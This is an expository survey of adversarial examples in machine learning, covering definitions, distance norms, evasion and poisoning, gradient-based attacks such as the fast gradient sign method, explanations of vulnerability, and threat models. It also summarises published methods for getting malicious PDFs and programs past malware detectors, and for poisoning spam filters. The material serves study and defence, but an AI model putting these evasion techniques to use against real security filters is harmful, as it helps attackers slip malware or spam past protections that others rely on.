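# Adversarial examples in deep learning: definitions and threat models since 2018

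## Background: classifiers, distances and attacks at test time

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The model might be a spam filter, a program that flags malicious files, or a neural network that names the object in a photograph. Research on such inputs began with spam in 2004. The field grew much larger after 2013, when researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere found that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice.

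Most papers since then have studied a narrower case, the norm-bounded adversarial example. To make one, an attacker takes an input that the model classifies correctly and changes it, by no more than a fixed distance, so that the model gives a different answer. Distance is a more natural measure for photographs than for emails or programs, since a program that no longer runs is useless to an attacker however close it is to the original.

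### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It works on numbers, so the input must first be converted into a vector, an ordered list of numeric features. This is easy for digital images because each pixel's brightness is already a number. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so becomes a vector of 784 numbers, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1. Emails and files require more decisions about which features to use. A spam filter may record whether each word in its vocabulary appears, and a detector of malicious PDFs may count how often each of about a hundred keywords occurs. This conversion, called the feature mapping, can discard a lot of information. For example, two emails with the same words in a different order may have the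 same vector.

The simplest classifiers in wide use are linear. They multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, is one example. A neural network chains many such weighted sums, with a nonlinear function after each layer.

Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that is small when the classifier's output fits the correct label and large when it does not. For a network that outputs a probability p for the correct label, a common loss is −ln p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training lowers the total loss over many labelled examples by moving the weights against the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. An attacker with access to the finished model can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input.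 That gradient has one entry per feature, and its entries show which features to raise and which to lower to increase the loss fastest.

Four pixels are enough to see this. Take the image x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5) and a linear classifier with the score

g(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃ + x₄,

which answers A when the score is negative and B otherwise. Here the score is 0.6 + 0.9 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the answer is A; suppose that A is right. The gradient of the score is (3, 1, −4, 1), which is just the list of weights, and it is the same for every image. The third pixel has the steepest slope, so darkening it moves the score towards B faster than an equal change to any other pixel. In a neural network the slopes differ from one input to the next, and the attacker has to recompute them along the way.

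### Three measures of a change

The perturbation, written δ, is the changed input minus the original. Three measures of its size dominate the literature:

- ‖δ‖₀, the ℓ0 norm, is the number of entries that are not zero.
- ‖δ‖₂, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- ‖δ‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest absolute value among the entries.

ℓ0 is commonly called a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling δ leaves the count unchanged. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used these three distances because earlier work had, and warned that no distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

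Let the attacker brighten the first pixel by 0.3 and darken the third by 0.4, so that δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two entries differ from zero, so ‖δ‖₀ = 2. The ℓ2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. The score rises by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, from −0.4 to 2.1, and the answer flips to B. Much smaller changes would have done, though which of them is smallest depends on the norm:

| Perturbation δ | New score | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
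|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0, −0.11, 0) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in an experiment. Only the second row is an allowed attack under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and only the third is allowed under an ℓ0 budget of 1. In the second row, every pixel moves by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is the best use of an ℓ∞ budget for a linear score. The fast gradient sign method applies the same step to neural networks.

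The measured size of a change also depends on the units. A change of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 102 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for testing robustness, therefore divides every entry by its permitted range before measuring distances.

When features are binary, the choice of norm hardly matters. Each changed entry moves by exactly 1, so the ℓ∞ norm is 1 if anything changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the ℓ0 count. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study inputs made of bits in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, and therefore treat the number of flipped bits, the Hamming distance, as the only meaningful measure.

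### Evasion and poisoning

In the four-pixel example, the attacker changed the input after training was over and left the classifier as it was. Security researchers call this evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes errors.

Spam filters have faced both evasion and poisoning. A spammer who pads a message with innocent words to get it delivered is evading the filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes an attack by Nelson and colleagues that used spam to poison the training set. The spam contained words typical of legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it misclassified legitimate messages as spam. Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because a planted example takes effect only through retraining, so the attacker must solve one optimisation problem with another inside it.

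The term "adversarial example" usually refers to evasion, although Biggio and Roli also call poisoned data "adversarial training examples". NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as separate types in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. An attacker attempting evasion or poisoning may know the model completely or hardly at all.

### From spam filters to photographs

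In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each feature change has a cost to the spammer and each spam message that gets through earns a reward. The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost altered message that the filter will pass, as long as the cost is less than the reward. The cost represents a real constraint because, as they point out, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product.

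In the main test, the reward was 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. The corpus held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A second filter, which allowed for the spammer's strategy, missed only 93, but this improvement depends heavily on the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and rewards exactly. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the naive Bayes filter missed 408 messages and the second filter missed 164.

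Real spammers do not have the filter's weights, and Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit messages and observe which ones the filter blocks. They measured cost as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message that the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. If every price is 1 and the features are yes-or-no entries for words, this is simply the number of words that differ, in other words the ℓ0 norm. Against two linear filters, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median cost of getting a spam message through ranged from 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list. The attack was slow. The median number of test messages ran from about 9,000 to 261,000, and in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other the method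 never found a place to start.

Both studies dealt with linear classifiers, and for some years nonlinear ones seemed to offer protection. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on just 0.025% of malicious PDFs when the detector was nonlinear. Biggio and Roli observe that this strategy was suited to linear detectors, so its failure was little evidence that nonlinear detectors would withstand a better strategy.

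*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) uses the gradient of the classifier's own score to choose how to change a malicious file. If g(x) is high for malicious inputs and x⁰ is the original file's vector, the attacker looks for the x that minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where d is some distance and d_max is the budget. For PDFs, the attack could only increase keyword counts, because deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws its boundary as far as it can from the training examples. The attack was much less effective against neural networks at first, because their scores are almost flat far from the boundary and the gradient there gives little direction. It became far more effective once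 the team added a term that drew the vector towards those of known legitimate files.

They also tried handwritten digits, and turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7" although it looked only faintly like one. That was a demonstration on the way to the malware results. For Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, images were the subject itself, and it was they who coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that solves

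minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f is the classifier, m the number of pixels, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label l, and searched for a weighting at which the network gave the wrong answer.

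The method worked on every image they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, they produced photographs that looked unchanged but that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion, measured as a root mean square over the pixels, was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, perturbations with a root mean square of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left the accuracy at 51%.

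The perturbations also caused errors in a network other than the one attacked. The team trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training data and attacked the first. The second misclassified 5.9% of the resulting images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar strength. When the team enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise.

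### Why the image result set the agenda

By then the work on spam was nine years old, but Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers still date the whole field from 2014. Much of the reason is that Szegedy and colleagues' result was surprising. Few people would expect a filter that weighs words to withstand a spammer who chooses the words. But according to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned, not to study attackers, and they expected that turning one object into another would take visible changes to its shape or background.

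The result also mattered well beyond security, because it raised doubts about whether deep networks generalise well. They had recently become the best available method for recognising objects, and their high scores on unseen test images had suggested that they did. Szegedy and colleagues asked how such a network could fail on images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They suggested that adversarial images might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but they left the question open. Photographs made the puzzle easy to grasp because anyone could see that the two pictures should have the same label, whereas a spam message with twenty extra words is plainly a different message.

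Depth contributed less to adversarial vulnerability than people first assumed. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the average distortion needed to defeat a plain linear classifier was 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) remarked that linear classifiers shared the problem, although people often took it for a flaw of deep networks. More broadly, they concluded that models with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

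The field adopted Szegedy and colleagues' way of measuring along with their result. They needed a tiny ℓ2 distance because it guaranteed that the picture still showed the same thing. Later work often made small perturbations part of the definition of an adversarial example, which Biggio and Roli call the main misconception about evasion. They argue that minimal perturbations are suited to measuring how sensitive a model is, but that an attacker who may change an input in certain ways would do better to make the model as confidently wrong as those changes permit than to stop at the smallest change that works. The convention has lasted. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still introduces the subject with a picture of a panda and a very small distance between two images.

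## The account given in 2018

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, brought together the security work and the image work for the general readers of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Goodfellow had co-written the image papers of 2013 and 2014, while McDaniel and Papernot worked on computer security. In their running example, an attacker wants a self-driving car's road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a yield sign.

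### The broad definition

The article opens with two cases. In one, an attacker slightly modifies an image so that a model mislabels it. In the other, an attacker alters an executable file's code so that the file gets past a malware detector. The article calls both results adversarial examples simply because an adversary produced them.

Goodfellow and Papernot, two of the three authors, had already helped to write the definition behind this usage. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post they wrote with four colleagues, applies the term to any input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. The definition does not mention an original input, a perturbation or a distance. In 2014, Goodfellow had used the term much more narrowly in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, to mean an example from the dataset with a small,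 worst-case perturbation applied to it.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a lecture, Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges that the field had no standard definition of adversarial examples and argues for the one from 2017. Under that definition, an attacker does not have to start from a clean input. For example, Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged it only as "material". The photograph counts as an adversarial example because he was looking for a setting that would fool the model, even though he never altered a pixel. The definition also judges errors against correct behaviour rather than human opinion. People are often the best available guide to what an image shows, but they also fall for optical illusions, and a model could in principle be harder to fool.

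The definition also depends on the attacker's intent, so an input can be an adversarial example even if it doesn't cause an error. If only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare models.

### Two optimisation problems

In its discussion of methods, the article narrows the subject to attackers who start from an input x that the model classifies correctly and add a perturbation δ. The perturbation has to be limited because a large change can alter the correct label. If an attacker paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, for example, a model that labels the result "yield" is right. For images, the article requires the altered picture to look very similar to a legitimate one, and it uses a norm as a proxy for that similarity.

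They then give two ways to state the attacker's task. One fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where J is the model's loss and y the correct label. The other is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, with any suitable norm in place of ℓ2:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t,

where t is the attacker's chosen wrong label. If the attacker has no preference among wrong labels, t can be any class except the correct one.

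The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how the answers to the two problems differ. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 was enough to raise its score from −0.4 to 0.05 and flip the label. The sizes of its four weights add up to 9, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that works is just over 0.4/9, or about 0.044. With a budget of 0.04, the first problem would still have a solution, but that solution would not change the label. Solving the first problem for many inputs gives an error rate at one budget, while solving the second gives each input's distance to the nearest error.

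In the lecture, Goodfellow says the norm lets researchers test a model on inputs outside the dataset without paying people to label every attacked image, which would be slow and expensive. Researchers instead copy the label of the clean image, and ε is how far they can move from that image before the copied label becomes unreliable. By this reasoning, ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's class, even if people can see the change. He calls the resulting contest a "toy game" that is clear and difficult enough for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security.

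### Three attack algorithms

Both problems are generally intractable for a neural network because the loss is not a convex function of the input, so a search can settle on a suboptimal solution. An attacker rarely needs the best solution, and the article describes three algorithms that use gradients to find a good enough perturbation. All three assume that the attacker has the model's parameters. An attacker without them can train a substitute model and attack that instead.

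**The fast gradient sign method** tackles the first problem under the ℓ∞ norm. It treats the loss near x as if it were a straight-line function of the input,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel i. As with the four-pixel classifier, the best use of the budget is then to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own slope:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

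The method takes one gradient computation. The 2018 article describes it as keeping the ℓ0 norm constant, evidently by mistake, since the method usually changes every pixel and the original paper bounds the ℓ∞ norm.

The approximation is crude but it works. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, which left them easy for people to read. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong. A maxout network, a neural network built from linear pieces, got 89.4% wrong, with average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled the photograph of a panda a gibbon at ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

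L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that uses a short history of gradients to estimate how a function curves. Szegedy and colleagues used it to minimise a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss. The procedure would find the exact minimum for a convex loss, but it is slow. An attacker can stop it early and accept a lower success rate. According to the 2018 article, Carlini and Wagner later found smaller perturbations with a different optimiser and purpose-built loss functions.

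**The Jacobian saliency method** changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it suits the ℓ0 norm. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, using a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network's output was 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The slope of the output is steep in that region and almost flat elsewhere, so it shows where a small change to the input will change the output a lot.

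A classifier with many classes has one such slope for every pair of input and output, and the table of all of them is the Jacobian matrix. For pixel i, let a be the slope of the target class's output and b the sum of the slopes of all the other outputs. The saliency of the pixel is

S(x, t)[i] = a · |b| if a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A high saliency value means that brightening the pixel raises the target class's score and lowers the rest. The algorithm computes the Jacobian, changes the most salient pixel, and repeats until the model outputs the label t or the number of changes reaches a limit.

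Very few single pixels met both conditions, so the method searched for pairs. For example, one pixel might have a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, meet both conditions. On a network that read MNIST digits, the method turned digits into a chosen wrong class 97.10% of the time. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and took less than a second per image.

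The 2018 article reports success rates near 100% for all three algorithms against undefended models on standard benchmarks. The fast gradient sign method suits an attacker who needs to generate many examples with little computation, but its perturbations are larger and may be easier to detect. It can also outperform L-BFGS where the gradient is tiny, because it uses only the gradient's sign. Defences of the time often stopped the two methods that need less computation, but L-BFGS almost always defeated them when given enough computing time.

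### The linear explanation

The 2018 article repeats the 2014 argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that adversarial examples arise because models extrapolate too linearly. Researchers had earlier speculated that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause.

For example, a linear classifier might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and answer A when the score is positive. If the score is 2, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 can flip the label by moving each input by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers it by only 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, but a thousand of them lower it by 3, to −1. With 10 inputs, the same budget lowers the score only to 1.97. To flip the label, the attacker would have to move each input by more than 2, which is more than twice the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1.

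In general, the shift is ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. As n grows, the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n. Random noise shifts the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each 0.03 step, the typical shift across 1,000 inputs would be about 0.003 × √1,000, or roughly 0.09.

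The example keeps the score fixed at 2 as the number of inputs changes. If ordinary scores also grew in proportion to n, extra inputs would give the attacker no advantage, so the calculation shows only what can happen in high dimensions. Experiments suggest that this often happens. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares versions of the same image datasets at different resolutions. On one dataset, the mean squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks.

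Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity is evidence that the assumption is roughly right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also reports that as an MNIST digit moved further along the gradient's sign, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range. The errors therefore filled broad regions, unlike the scattered points that Szegedy and colleagues had compared to rational numbers.

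A radial basis function network responds strongly only near stored reference points and is far from linear. It still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions tested were hard to train.

Linearity could also explain why different models make the same mistakes, if they all learn roughly the same weights. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that linear behaviour accounted for a significant share of the shared errors, but not all.

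In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make two objections to the linear account. Other researchers had found adversarial examples where the classifier does not behave linearly, and less linear classifiers had not turned out to be more robust. The linear account explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it does little to explain why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see.

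### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' answer is that those patterns really do predict the label. In their paper a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write the two possible labels as y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

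where E is the average over the data. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature helps predict the class of ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not distinguish a non-robust feature from a robust one that predicts the label equally well.

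The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, nearly the whole training set now looked mislabelled. A photograph that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The new network should have learned nothing useful if the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first one.

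Some visible information can leak into the randomly relabelled set, so the team also ran a stricter version in which every class took the label of the next class on the list. All the dogs, for example, were labelled "frog", so a network that relied on the visible shape of a dog would get real dogs wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations carried information about the target classes.

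In a second experiment the team tried to take non-robust features out of the data. They started from a robust network, one that had learned from attacked images. For each training image they built a new one that produced nearly the same activity in that network's last hidden layer, beginning from an unrelated photograph. They then trained a fresh network on the new images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The attacks in this table had ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5:

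| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| On attacked images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data. The gap to the 82.48% achieved by training on attacked images leaves much unexplained. That gap was far wider when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Training on the rebuilt data gave 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for training on attacked images. They found that the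 rebuilt data still contained non-robust features.

The linear and non-robust accounts are compatible: the linear account describes how a network adds up many faint signals, and the non-robust account explains why those signals are worth adding up. In a simplified model with two Gaussian classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the ℓ2 distance that limits the attacker and the distance that best separates the classes. Whether a pattern is non-robust therefore depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make, and people choose those limits.

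### What researchers have found since

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that non-robust features might not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran had already built some that fooled one network but from which a new network learned nothing about the target class. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and set out to measure how common they are. They attacked one network and ran the resulting examples through four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The other networks' outputs should change if a perturbation alters a real pattern in the data, but should hardly change if it exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

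On CIFAR-10, many of the examples from the weakest attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used non-robust features. The bugs were also fragile. When the team applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to examples designed not to transfer, 85.7% went back to their original label, whereas 95.1% of examples from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds, but their result means that the cause of an error can depend on the attack's budget.

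Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful. According to the summary of that paper in *Natural Jammers* (2026), these features are shortcuts that help a network trained on labelled examples but do not carry over to other ways of learning.

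Two papers from 2025 link adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts then overlap, so a perturbation aimed at one concept disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that this interference is enough to create adversarial vulnerability. It also finds that models with similar training data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause. It also suggests, on theoretical grounds, that superposition could account for every known feature of adversarial examples.

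Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, return to geometry and still call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog is enough to move it into the "cat" set.

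Among 18 networks of varying robustness, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. The pattern also appeared in CLIP, which learns to match images with text rather than with a fixed list of labels. In CLIP, the set for a string of gibberish was as large as the set for a real description. These results make the geometric account plausible, but a correlation across 18 networks does not establish causation, and the account does not explain why training produces such large sets.

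### The exception for malware

All these explanations concern small changes to images. In a one-sentence exception for malware, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot replace visual similarity with the requirement that the changed file still be a legitimate executable and still carry out its malicious logic.

An altered program must still work to be of use to the attacker. A norm doesn't test this, because it measures only the difference between two lists of numbers. Changing one byte can stop a program from starting, even though the ℓ0 distance is 1, the smallest possible for any change. Rebuilding a program from the same source code with different compiler settings can change a large share of its bytes without changing its behaviour. A distance limit therefore allows some files that are useless to the attacker and excludes others that would work.

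The article requires a norm that appropriately measures similarity, but no norm captures whether a modified program still works. Resemblance between pictures comes in degrees, and a small enough change to the pixels almost always preserves it. A program either still does its job or does not, and two nearly identical files can differ in this respect. Researchers can add the requirement that the program still works to the optimisation problem as a separate constraint, as later work on malware does. That constraint then determines which attacks are possible, and a limit on distance is needed only if something else about the attacker's situation requires one.

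Goodfellow drew much the same conclusion in the lecture. He considered the ℓ∞ norm relevant mainly to recognising objects in images, and wrote that for malware the interesting changes are transformations of code that preserve its function. The 2018 article makes a similar point about verification, the attempt to prove that a model makes no errors within some region. It warns that even if a defender proves that no adversarial example exists within a given ℓ∞ distance, an attacker may find a change that keeps the true class and lies well outside that distance.

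## What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A defence that stops one attacker may be useless against another, so a claim that a model is robust needs a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, what they know about the model and which changes they can make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. No classifier withstands an attacker with no limits, who could replace the whole image or flip bits in the network's weights.

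Threat models are useful even when nobody is likely to attack. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for failures has a much better chance, so a system that withstands a strong attacker will probably not fail by chance either. The right attacker to assume depends on the purpose of the test. A study of whether spammers can fool a particular filter should assume a different attacker from a study of how badly a car's vision system could fail.

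### Goals

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* lists an even easier goal, making the model less confident in the right answer.

With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. A malicious file can be mislabeled only as "benign", which is what the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues add that defenders may not care about attacks that make a harmless program look malicious.

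Biggio and Roli use "targeted" in another sense, for attacks on particular inputs or users. An attack meant to make a face-recognition system mistake one employee for anybody else is targeted in their sense but untargeted in the more common one. They also classify attacks by whether they get something past the system, make it useless to legitimate users, or extract private information. Evasion is usually the first kind, while the poisoned spam that caused a filter to block legitimate mail is the second.

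All of this assumes that the attacker needs the model to make an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) warns that studying adversarial examples may miss something important about a system's security if an attacker has an easier way to achieve the same goal.

### Capabilities

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's capability into two parts. The first is whether the attacker can poison the training data or only attempt evasion. The second is which changes the application allows, such as changes to an image within a budget ε, or changes to a malicious program that keep it working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) define one set of constraints for the feature vector and another for the real object in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

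Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits describe real attackers poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They argue that a model that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This is plausible for an attacker who can upload any image file, but less convincing for malware, where the nearby vector that the model misclassifies may not correspond to any working program.

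Many papers also assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can set the model's input features directly. Someone who tampers with a road sign can't do this, because a camera and preprocessing software turn the sign into the model's input. Papers on adversarial examples also rarely specify a limit on the attacker's computing power, although cryptographers routinely do. A modest increase in the computing time an attack needs gives little protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), for example, does not count a model as more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

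### Knowledge

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X the feature space, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat marks a component that the attacker can only estimate. Pierazzi and colleagues use the same scheme with g in place of f.

| Case | Knowledge | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
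| Grey-box, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the kind of algorithm, plus similar data |
| Grey-box, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features, plus similar data |
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | The task, and a rough idea of the features and data |

In the first grey-box case, for example, a spammer might know that a filter uses naive Bayes and which words it looks for, but have neither its training messages nor its weights. The spammer could estimate the weights by collecting other emails and training a copy of the filter on them. In the second case, the spammer would not know that the filter uses naive Bayes, so they would also have to guess which algorithm to use for the copy.

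Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker, whom some papers call "zero-knowledge", knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data showed animals. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the features the classifier uses. For example, if a malware detector judges programs by what they do when they run, adding code that never runs will not change its classification.

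Labels for the attacker's knowledge vary between papers. In *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters but not that it has a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that researchers use "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different things. *SoK* (2024), a review of attackers' knowledge, finds the division into white-box and black-box too shallow, and also considers access to data, computing resources, code and training settings. A paper that states each component of the attacker's knowledge and access separately avoids much of this confusion.

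### Why the attacker should know the defence

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning, arguing that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works, because its designers cannot count on keeping the method hidden.

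A defence may still rely on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Fresh random numbers for every input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

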